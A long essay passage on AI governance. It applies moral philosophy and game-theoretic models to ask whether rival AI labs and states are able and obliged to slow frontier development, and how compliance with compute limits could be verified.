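The most common objection to a slowdown is about states' willingness to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics of a ban on superintelligence mostly argue that each state has an incentive to defect, although its own models suggest that this could change. Such an incentive may explain why a state will not hold back, but it does not make the state unable to.

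Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, holds that a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. For example, Joe cares so little about his neighbour that he will certainly never try to help her, but he is able to help because he would tend to succeed if he tried.

Estlund extends the argument to people who cannot bring themselves to act. Some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Anyone planning a meeting may have to take this into account, but the men are still morally required to attend without discriminating. A failure of motivation can itself be a moral fault, and it would be strange if having the fault removed the duty.

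A lab that tried to train its models more slowly, and did not give up, would almost certainly succeed. The pressure from racing rivals is real, but the lab is still able to slow down, and it probably would if the law required it and the penalties were severe. Vranas makes a similar point about addiction, noting that smokers who seem unable to stop do not smoke on aeroplanes, and that kleptomaniacs generally do not steal in front of a police officer.

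It matters whether "cannot" refers to the company or to its chief executive. If the chief executive orders a slowdown and the board replaces them, the chief executive was unable to slow the company. But the company was able to slow down, because its board could have supported the order, so it cannot treat its own directors' decision as an outside obstacle.

David Wiens argues in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands if someone has made a good-faith effort to overcome it. Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, stands by his view that people may be able to do what they cannot bring themselves to do. Even if Wiens is right, a lab would have to make a serious effort at restraint before it could use unwillingness as an excuse.

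A harder question is whether extreme danger can make a group unable to act. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) asks whether the German military could have overthrown Hitler. It had weapons, training and access to him, but informants were everywhere, and any soldier who began to plan a coup risked execution. She concludes that, for all practical purposes, the soldiers could not do their parts, so the military was unable to overthrow him. Wringe thinks the soldiers together could have stopped Hitler, and that fear and the danger of betrayal explain better than inability why they may have had no obligation to do so.

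By Vranas's definition, Wringe is right, because someone who would lose something by acting is still able to act. Treating the loss as an inability would also hide the important question of whether it is too great for what is at stake. A soldier who faces execution has a strong case that it is, much stronger than that of a lab that might lose revenue or its place in the race, particularly when the lab's own work is part of the danger.

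Predictions about what people will do still matter for choosing policies. Estlund discusses an imaginary economy, devised by Joseph Carens, in which taxes make everyone's income equal but people still work to earn as much as they can before tax. Even if human nature makes people too selfish for this, Estlund thinks justice might require it of them. He writes in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) that a theory of justice is not defective just because no society is ever likely to meet its standard. But he also thinks any proposal for real institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will behave.

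Amodei's statement is most plausible as a claim about policy. A plan that relied on every rival to stop voluntarily might well be worthless, but the rivals could still have a duty to stop, since expecting them to break a duty doesn't show that they don't have one.

### Professor Procrastinate

A lab still has to decide what to do when it expects others to break their duty. Philosophers discuss a similar problem using an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, and he is able to do both. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the journal can ask someone else.

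Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists think what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later, so he ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter took the actualist side in 1986. They also thought he ought to accept and write the review, which seems to contradict the claim that he ought to decline.

Their answer is that someone who ought to do two things together may not have to do each of them separately. Estlund compares this to steak sauce, which is good to have with steak but may be useless without it. Jackson and Pargetter add that what the professor ought to do depends on which options are being compared. He should accept and write the review if that is an option, but decline if the only alternative is accepting without writing it.

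Lawford-Smith objects that the professor has only one set of options, which includes accepting and writing the review. He still has that option even though he will not take it. But she agrees that what ought to happen in a good world can be a poor guide to what ought to happen in a bad one. In a world without assaults, nobody would need to carry a weapon for self-defence, but it does not follow that people should go unarmed where assaults are common.

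A lab would resemble the professor if it refused to sign an agreement because it expected to break it later. An actualist might say that the lab ought not to sign, since a broken agreement could be worse than none. But this would hardly excuse the lab, which could both sign and comply, and even Jackson and Pargetter would say that it ought to do both.

A lab that expects *others* to defect is in a different position, because it cannot choose for them. Even a possibilist can treat the rivals' decisions as fixed when asking what this one lab should do. Slowing down and sharing safety data may be the best thing all five labs can do together, but that doesn't mean lab A should share its data with four rivals who will use it to race.

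Lawford-Smith's main example shows what remains of a member's duty in such a case. Four furniture removers, Kewa, Tom, Mark and Jonno, drop a piano on a child, and it takes all four to lift it. The company has a duty to lift it. But if the other three are going to run away, Kewa has no duty to stand there pushing at a piano he cannot move. He should look for other people to help him lift it.

She concludes that when everyone's help is necessary, each member must do their share unless they reasonably believe that someone else will not. If Tom, Mark and Jonno are already bending down with their hands on the piano, Kewa cannot justify refusing by saying he doubts they will do their part. Members must act by default and need good evidence to believe that others will refuse. Each member's share also includes trying to persuade the rest.

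Her rule changes with the kind of task:

| What the task needs | What each member must do |
|---|---|
| Every contribution helps a little | Their share, whatever the others do |
| Everyone must contribute | Their share, unless they reasonably believe someone will refuse |
| A certain number must contribute | Their share, unless they reasonably believe enough others will |
| A certain number, and extra helpers get in the way | Their share, unless they reasonably believe their help would do harm |

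Lawford-Smith wrote these rules for organised groups, which the labs together are not, but her reasoning about futile effort applies to them too. Expecting others to defect does not excuse a lab from holding back if each lab's restraint slows the frontier a little. It can be an excuse if a single defector can undo the whole effort, but a lab that has never made its rivals a serious offer has little evidence that they would refuse.

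On Lawford-Smith's account, a group can be to blame for failing even when none of its members is. This could happen if every lab had good but misleading evidence that another would defect. She expects such cases to be rare, since usually at least one member is also at fault.

### The chance of success

The remaining objection is that a slowdown would probably fail even if the labs attempted it. Philosophers usually define feasibility more carefully than ordinary speech does, where "infeasible" often just means unlikely. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* defines a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. It distinguishes a yes-or-no sense, which excludes things such as breaking a law of nature, from a sense that comes in degrees. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood similarly ask how likely an agent would be to succeed if it tried.

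The words "if it tried" make a large difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the labs will try to slow AI, and a 60% chance that they will succeed if they do. Ignoring the possibility that they succeed without trying, the overall chance of a slowdown is

0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%.

A forecaster should give the slowdown a 6% chance of happening, but its feasibility, meaning its chance of success if the labs tried, is 60%. The 6% is low mostly because the labs are unwilling to try, so anyone who calls the slowdown infeasible on that basis is treating their unwillingness as an excuse.

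It is easy enough to say when a person or an organised group is trying to do something. A company, for example, tries to launch a product when it adopts a plan and its staff begin to carry it out. It is much less clear what it would mean for five labs with no common plan to try to slow AI.

If the actors count as trying to slow AI only when all of them keep to an adequate limit, success is almost guaranteed by definition, and calling the slowdown feasible tells us very little. If they count as trying when each does whatever it thinks best, they may fail despite being entirely willing, for example because one caps its computing power while another delays releases and a third campaigns for a treaty. If they count as trying once they have signed an agreement, success depends partly on whether some later choose to cheat, so unwillingness again affects whether the slowdown counts as feasible.

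Collins reports that Sean Aas allows a group to count as trying simply because every member tries. She objects that groups can do many things without trying to. People who buy milk, for example, help to standardise its price without thinking about it. That is a good point about abilities in general, but nobody expects the labs to keep to a common limit by accident. For the AI race, a sensible definition of a group's attempt is that each lab honestly tries to agree on a limit and keep to it. The slowdown could still fail because of misunderstandings, poor monitoring or the actions of outsiders, and an assessment of its feasibility should measure these risks.

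Suppose five labs have agreed on a limit, and each has an 80% chance of keeping to it, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

Each lab is fairly reliable, but the agreement is more likely to fail than to hold. This is the best argument for pessimism about large agreements, and it gets stronger as more parties join. With ten such labs, the agreement would have only an 11% chance of holding.

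The same arithmetic also means modest improvements have large effects. If each lab's chance of complying rises from 80% to 95%, the chance that all five comply rises from 33% to 77%. The chance of success is higher still if the agreement can survive one defector.

| Chance that each lab complies | All five comply | At least four comply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 74% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% |
| 95% | 77% | 98% |

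Real labs would watch each other, so their choices would not be independent. If all five always did the same thing, the chance that they all complied would be 80%, the same as for each one alone. If each lab tended to cheat when it saw the rest complying, the chance could fall well below the 33% for independent labs. Promises that take effect only when others make them too are one way to push the labs towards acting alike.

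The reason a lab might fail to comply also matters. The figures measure feasibility if the lab might misread the rules, or if one of its teams might exceed the limit without telling management. If the lab might decide to cheat, the figures are instead a forecast of its behaviour. Other labs need that forecast when deciding how far to rely on the lab, but it does not excuse the lab for cheating.

The actors can change many of these probabilities. Clearer definitions would prevent honest mistakes, inspections would expose breaches, and an agreement with some slack would survive a failure. Current technology and law may not allow all this, but feasibility depends partly on what the labs and governments build. It can also change over time. Collins suggests that the East German people may have been more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969, and a pause that was infeasible in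 2023 may likewise become feasible.

This makes Amodei's position harder to interpret. Pacing the frontier and pausing it both require common limits, outside checks and some confidence that rivals will comply. If the labs and governments can establish these for pacing, only some further difference could make a pause infeasible. A pause might demand more patience from rivals, for example, or offer a bigger reward for cheating. Those would be reasons to expect a pause to be harder, and they might justify choosing pacing instead, but they do not show that a pause is impossible.

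No general rule determines how low the chance of success must be before a group counts as unable. Collins thinks the cut-off probably depends on the context, including how much is at stake.

### Inability of one's own making

Actors can make a slowdown less feasible as well as more. The man who flew to Seattle could not keep his promise after take-off, but few people would accept this as an excuse. Vranas can explain why, even though he thinks the obligation to be in Boston had ended by then. At 8:30 the man still had that obligation, so he was also obliged not to do anything that would make him miss the wedding. He broke this second obligation by boarding the plane. He would have been to blame for boarding even if the woman had called off the wedding a moment later.

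A lab can put itself in a similar position by opposing the rules that would make coordination possible. Suppose competition law forbids labs to agree on a limit, a legislature considers an exemption, and lab A lobbies successfully against it. A year later A cannot lawfully join an agreement, but on both Vranas's view and Sinnott-Armstrong's, the law alone does not clear it. On Vranas's view, A no longer has a duty to join, but it may have done wrong by lobbying, and if so it is to blame for the bad consequences. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, A may still have the duty and be breaking it.

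Such lobbying would be wrong only if A knew, or should have known, that it was blocking a necessary means of coordination and had no good reason to. A might, for example, have opposed the exemption because it was badly written, and supported a better one.

Financial commitments can create a similar problem. If a lab agrees to huge payments for computing power that it can meet only by releasing stronger models as fast as possible, slowing down later becomes much more expensive. A lab that signed such contracts knowing it might soon need to slow down has less right to complain about the cost.

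An agent can also lose an ability through no fault of its own. Vranas contrasts the man on the plane with a debtor who is robbed ten minutes before a loan is due. She is not to blame for missing the deadline, but she must still repay the bank as soon as she can. Similarly, a lab that loses the chance to join an agreement because of an unexpected court ruling would not be to blame, but it would still have to look for another way to help.

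In another of Vranas's examples, you have lost a friend's rare book abroad and cannot return it by the time you promised. If you then get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit your friend almost as well, you ought to buy it. Similarly, a lab that has helped defeat one law should support another that would serve the same purpose, or open itself to inspection without waiting for a law.

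Labs could try to create excuses for one another. Lawford-Smith considers members of a group who conspire to escape a duty by agreeing that none will do their part. Each then has excellent evidence that the others will not act, so none has a duty to do a share that would be futile, but all are to blame for the conspiracy.

Rival labs could produce much the same result without meeting in secret. Whenever the head of one lab says a slowdown will never happen, the others gain a little evidence that this lab will not take part, and they can cite it when they refuse. Someone who sincerely expects rivals to refuse does not have to hide it, but they can avoid adding to the problem by also saying what their own lab would do if the rivals agreed.

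## Whether rivals would hold back if they could rely on each other

A lab may race only because it expects its rivals to, or because it wants to win and would keep racing even if they all stopped. Either kind of lab is able to slow down. Good evidence that its rivals had slowed would be enough to persuade a lab that races out of fear, but a lab that wants to win would use their restraint to pull ahead.

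Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that rival labs might be in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than both race. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each lab prefers to hold back if, and only if, it can rely on the other to do the same. Seeing every lab race doesn't show which game they are in, because labs that distrust each other race in both.

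### Two labs and a catastrophe

Suppose two evenly matched labs, A and B, each decide once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Winning safely is worth 1 to a lab and losing safely is worth 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits, worth 0.5 to each. A catastrophe is worth −C to each lab, so if C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

If one lab races alone, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise it wins. If both race, the chance is 25%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe. These are A's expected payoffs, meaning its average results weighted by probability:

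| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| A races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A does better by holding back too when

0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C,

which is true when C is above about 2.3. If A is sure that B will race, A does better by holding back when

−0.15C > 0.375 − 0.25C,

which is true when C is above 3.75. The game therefore changes as the catastrophe gets worse:

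| C | Both hold back | One races alone | Its rival holds back | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.125 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.375 | Assurance game |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.75 | −0.875 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on how far it trusts B. If p is the probability that B holds back, A should hold back when

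p(0.15C − 0.35) > (1 − p)(0.375 − 0.1C).

The left side is what A gains by holding back if B does too, and the right side is what A loses by holding back if B races. Labs that take the danger more seriously can cooperate with less trust. A needs to be at least 83% confident that B will hold back when C is 2.5, but only 43% when C is 3 and about 13% when C is 3.5.

These results depend on one lab's restraint cutting the risk from 25% to 15%. If a single racing lab were as dangerous as two, racing alone would be worth 0.75 − 0.25C, and mutual restraint would become stable once C passed 1. But restraint would never be the better reply to a rival that races, because it would not lower the risk. The labs would therefore remain in an assurance game however high C rose.

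The labs may also value the outcomes differently. If C is 4 for A and 2 for B, A holds back and B races, whatever the other does. A then gets −0.6 and B gets 0.55. More trust would not help, because A already predicts B's behaviour correctly.

C is hard to estimate for a real lab. A company that cared only about money could lose at most everything it has, and losing the race might cost it nearly as much. If so, C would be close to zero and the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The people who run the company would lose their lives and their families, so C is much higher for them.

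Each lab could hold back in any of the three games, but the game they are in affects how likely an attempt to coordinate is to succeed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab that signs an agreement still has a reason to break it, while in an assurance game, neither wants to leave once it sees the other complying.

Public statements by lab leaders do not show whether each lab would slow down if its rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that each lab would slow if its rivals did. But labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a mutual pause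 to a mutual race, and each would still race if its rivals paused. To rule that out, we would need to know whether a lab would stay paused if its rivals had already stopped and could not catch it cheating.

### Changing the payoffs

The idea that labs could change the game is older than the present race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, worried that competition would lead companies to spend too little on safety. By "cooperating" they meant keeping up an acceptable level of that spending, not slowing down. They identified five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

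- It is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- It expects to gain more if everyone cooperates.
- It expects to lose less if it cooperates and the others do not.
- It expects to gain less by taking advantage of the others.
- It expects to lose more if nobody cooperates.

When C is 1, the two labs above are in a prisoner's dilemma, and racing alone is worth 0.70. A fine on racing of more than 0.2, a fifth of the value of winning, makes mutual restraint worth more than racing alone, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. A fine of more than 0.275 makes restraint each lab's best choice whatever its rival does. A regulator could therefore change what the labs do without making racing ruinous.

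Askell and colleagues add that an assurance game is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because anything that solves the dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but not the other way round. Better information can be enough to solve an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a lab is better off racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. If the labs face the same choice many times, they can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, which makes even a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. Both trust and distrust can also be self-reinforcing.

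Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same kind of table to argue against racing to AGI. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and change them in steps, using the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| | Both hold back | One races alone | Its rival holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters of racing assume | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
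| Winning is worth less than they think | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and this stays true even if a mutual race becomes more dangerous. The dilemma ends only when racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Such an advantage might require a very large lead, and rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before its lead grew that large.

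Their last step, which produces a clear assurance game, is less convincing. They assign mutual restraint a higher value because cooperation could reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps of war. This assumes that cooperation would work, which is what sceptics doubt.

They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes others more likely to follow. In a later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could prompt China to race by racing itself. They also note that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. This makes it harder for the two states to reassure each other,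 even if both would prefer restraint.

### Two states deciding whether to pause

Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model of two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage over the loser) to 1 (winner takes all)
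- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, C, compared with the value of a safe win
- technological uncertainty, σ, which reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and makes the result depend less on who is ahead

They assume that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time and that a state that wins after pausing never does. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Typical estimates of the risk of extinction are around 5%, while respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

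The model produces four situations, called worlds. In "Safe Harmony", each state pauses whatever the other does. In "Preemption", both race, and no other outcome is stable. "Trust" is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds for C:

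| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in the world of Trust. This range is very wide when the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty. Two states could then consider losing control eight times as bad as winning is good and still race if they did not trust each other.

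A gap between the states changes this. Suppose σ is 0.1, W is 1, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both do the same thing. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races when the leader pauses because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This supports the worry that followers would exploit a leader's restraint, although a higher C would stop them.

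The model has several limits, most of which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Real states act over years and can respond to each other, more than two may matter, and leaders worry about elections as well as national survival. The model also has no option between racing and pausing, so it is of little use for studying pacing. And when both states "pause" in the model, one of them still wins the race to superintelligence, but safely. A real moratorium would keep both from winning for as long as it lasted, so it might be harder to sustain than these thresholds suggest.

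They argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government now values avoiding a catastrophe enough to exceed the thresholds.

### Labs that can watch each other

Models of one-off choices leave out that real labs can see some of what their rivals do and respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two labs that can change speed at any time, between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A lab's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant rate g, which is below the labs' top speed.

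There is no danger while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and its probability per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on how far ahead of safety the lab has gone. A disaster permanently ends both labs' profits. Unless that happens, a lab's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress reduces them at a smaller rate β.

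Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both labs always go at full speed. In pacing, a lab that is behind catches up while the leader decides whether to wait for it, and once level they advance together at the speed of the safety threshold. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither lab can gain by departing from it alone. The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single figure for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

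| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The cutoffs reflect what a lab gives up by slowing. Racing adds capability faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both labs race, each one's progress partly cancels the other's gains, so profits grow only (1 − g)(α − β) faster than if both pace. A lab that paces while its rival races gives up the full (1 − g)α. The range in which both patterns are equilibria is therefore (1 − g)β wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts a lab, the wider the range in which labs can be stuck in a race that neither wants.

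In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so both patterns are equilibria. If its rival always races, a leader that slows until the rival catches up and then races again earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout. That small loss is enough to keep a profit-seeking lab racing, even though both labs would do better if both paced.

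When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both labs prefer a mutual race to mutual pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They prefer the race because the danger to their profits is small compared with the growth they would give up by pacing.

Faster safety research, higher risk and more patient labs all favour pacing. But pacing may fail if the labs have already gone too far beyond the threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up would then mean so much lost growth and continued danger that the labs prefer to keep racing. In this model, labs that postpone an agreement may lose the chance of a stable one.

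Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag of L, and safety advances at a fraction g of the labs' top speed. A lab that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone can respond. With a six-month lag and g at one half, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. When the hazard is low, pacing fails even with a short lag. At intermediate hazard levels, it survives only if the lag is short enough. At high levels, it can survive any lag, although mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Outside evaluators could shorten the lag if they can reliably track models before release.

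Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, examines detection and trust more closely. In its model, a lab that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing AI, so it ends when both labs have stopped. If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a lab that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

Even perfect observation does not remove the effects of rivalry. In one example, labs whose market shares did not depend on progress would stop after about 1.0 units of development time. If progress also won them market share, they could continue for up to 3.5 units, by which time the hazard would have risen from 0.3 to 0.8.

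If news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, both labs may race until disaster strikes. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how likely each lab thinks it is that the other is not a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, both race to disaster. When it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race forever. When it is high, two labs that are not fanatics are very unlikely to race forever.

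More transparency does not always help. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each lab to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, so neither goes first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only once detection is faster still. This is a reason to agree on a common stopping date, so that no lab gains by waiting for the others.

Both models have only two labs, which care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if labs also counted the losses to society. The labs in the models also know the hazard, whereas real labs disagree about how dangerous their work is. A lab that underestimated the hazard might believe it was in the range where only racing is stable.

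### How much the prize speeds up the race

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model follows three labs as they progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The earlier a lab reaches that endpoint, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the total value at stake. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

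Gan takes two main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Labs at that speed spend half their computing power on capability research and, Gan assumes, 5% on safety. Computing power doubles every six months. Gan sets the strength of the contest to make racing labs choose that half share for capability research, so the model does not independently predict their choice.

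Two things make the labs go faster than they would under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two share the loss. It also gains a better chance of winning the prize. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points, while a common rule would accept a cut of 0.25 points. Gan tests how much higher spending on safety would help:

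| Share of computing power spent on safety | Risk if labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Safety spending alone achieves much less than a common rule. It makes development less dangerous, but the labs still race, and speeding up cancels part of the gain. The 53.6% figure also depends on an odd result. With a quarter of their computing power on safety, the racing labs put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers, because serving customers has no value in the model. Real labs need revenue, so they would probably speed up less, and the risk would be lower.

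The common rule is also closer to a pause than to pacing. With 5% of computing power spent on safety, it cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06% and extends the time to arrival from 18 months to 69. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

A single lab that adopted the common rule's research share would lower the risk from 75% to 57%, partly because its two rivals would slow from 50% to 35%. Gan stresses that this reduction is only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Even so, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be a very large benefit from one company's decision, if the figure were anywhere near right.

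The risk also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But this leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the same findings.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would still lower it to 3.8%, but the gap between racing and coordination would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also assumes that each lab sticks to a fixed research share, that safety knowledge builds up steadily, and that the danger stops when the period ends.

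Gan concludes that a voluntary agreement on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can hold without government enforcement. They disagree mainly because labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can see a rival break away and start racing in response. Which model is more realistic depends largely on how soon labs would notice cheating and whether they could still respond in time.

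### From what is stable to what is owed

In an assurance game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, so it can last, but that doesn't establish that anyone has a duty to hold back. Mutual racing is an equilibrium too, and if stability were enough to create a duty, the labs would have as much of a duty to race as to hold back. The case for a duty of restraint has to rest on something else, such as the wrong of endangering people or the value of preventing a disaster.

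A duty also does not disappear just because restraint is unstable. A prisoner's dilemma explains why a lab would be tempted to race and why its rivals should not simply trust it, but it does not excuse endangering people.

The models also take the players' values as given, but morality can require players to care about more than they do. Björnsson asks what a group's members would bring about if they cared as much as morality can demand. In the two-lab example, labs that gave proper weight to everyone at risk would surely put C far above 3.75. If one lab's restraint lowered the risk, each would hold back without needing to trust the other. So when a lab says it is trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, its own priorities may be as much a cause as its situation.

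Caring more would not always be enough without a way for labs to rely on each other. If one racing lab were as dangerous as two, even labs that cared a great deal might race, each believing that the world would be better off if it won.

The models are most useful for working out what a duty to organise requires. If the labs are in an assurance game, they mainly need early and reliable information about one another, much of which they could provide themselves. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a way to deter cheating, either by racing in response or through penalties, which may require a government. Nobody knows which game they are in, but in both, each lab would be better off under an agreement that held than in a race. Each therefore has a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to help make such an agreement possible.

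The harder case is when the danger to profits is so low that every lab prefers to race. The labs then have no selfish reason to agree to slow down, even if the danger to everyone else is serious. A duty to slow down would have to rest entirely on what they owe other people, and governments would have little reason to expect the labs to organise a slowdown themselves.

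## Whether the means to coordinate a slowdown exist

Labs and states that want to slow down need a way to check that others are doing the same. They also need an agreed measure of how capable AI has become, and rival companies may need legal permission to make an agreement. None of this fully exists. Whether these gaps excuse anyone from coordinating depends on whether they make coordination impossible, make it a burden to weigh against the danger, or can still be closed.

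### Checking on computing power

Computing power is probably the easiest part of AI development for one state to check in another. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Two proposals from 2025 would use this to enforce limits on training. Both measure a training run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

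The draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would stop progress towards superintelligence, not just slow it. States that joined would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor any run above 10²². For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

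To enforce the limits, states would first find existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services. They would track new chips from the factory onwards. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

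One H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 unmonitored chips would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so small clusters are little threat to the ban on new models. But the same chips could reach the limit on further training of an existing model in about five months.

A larger hidden stock of chips would be more dangerous. At half speed, finishing a run in 30 days would take roughly this many H100s:

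| Size of training run | H100s needed | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 800 | $25 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 8,000 | $250 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 80,000 | $2.5 billion |

A government could hide 800 chips much more easily than 80,000, so a low limit is harder to verify than a high one. A pause is therefore much harder to verify than pacing only if it requires states to return to smaller training runs, as Scher and colleagues want, rather than freeze runs at their current size.

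Their draft would also create the organised group that states now lack. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections and propose changes. Its head could tighten the limits immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. One weakness is that the Council must approve surprise inspections. Since it acts only by consensus, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on satellites and spies.

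The agreement would need many members to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think their plan would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in 2025, but that states lacked the political will.

### Building limits into chips

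The other proposal, the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), would build some of the limits into the hardware. Its example of a starting threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft agreement. It combines controls on the chips with registers of their owners, identity checks on people who rent computing power, export controls and quotas on chip production.

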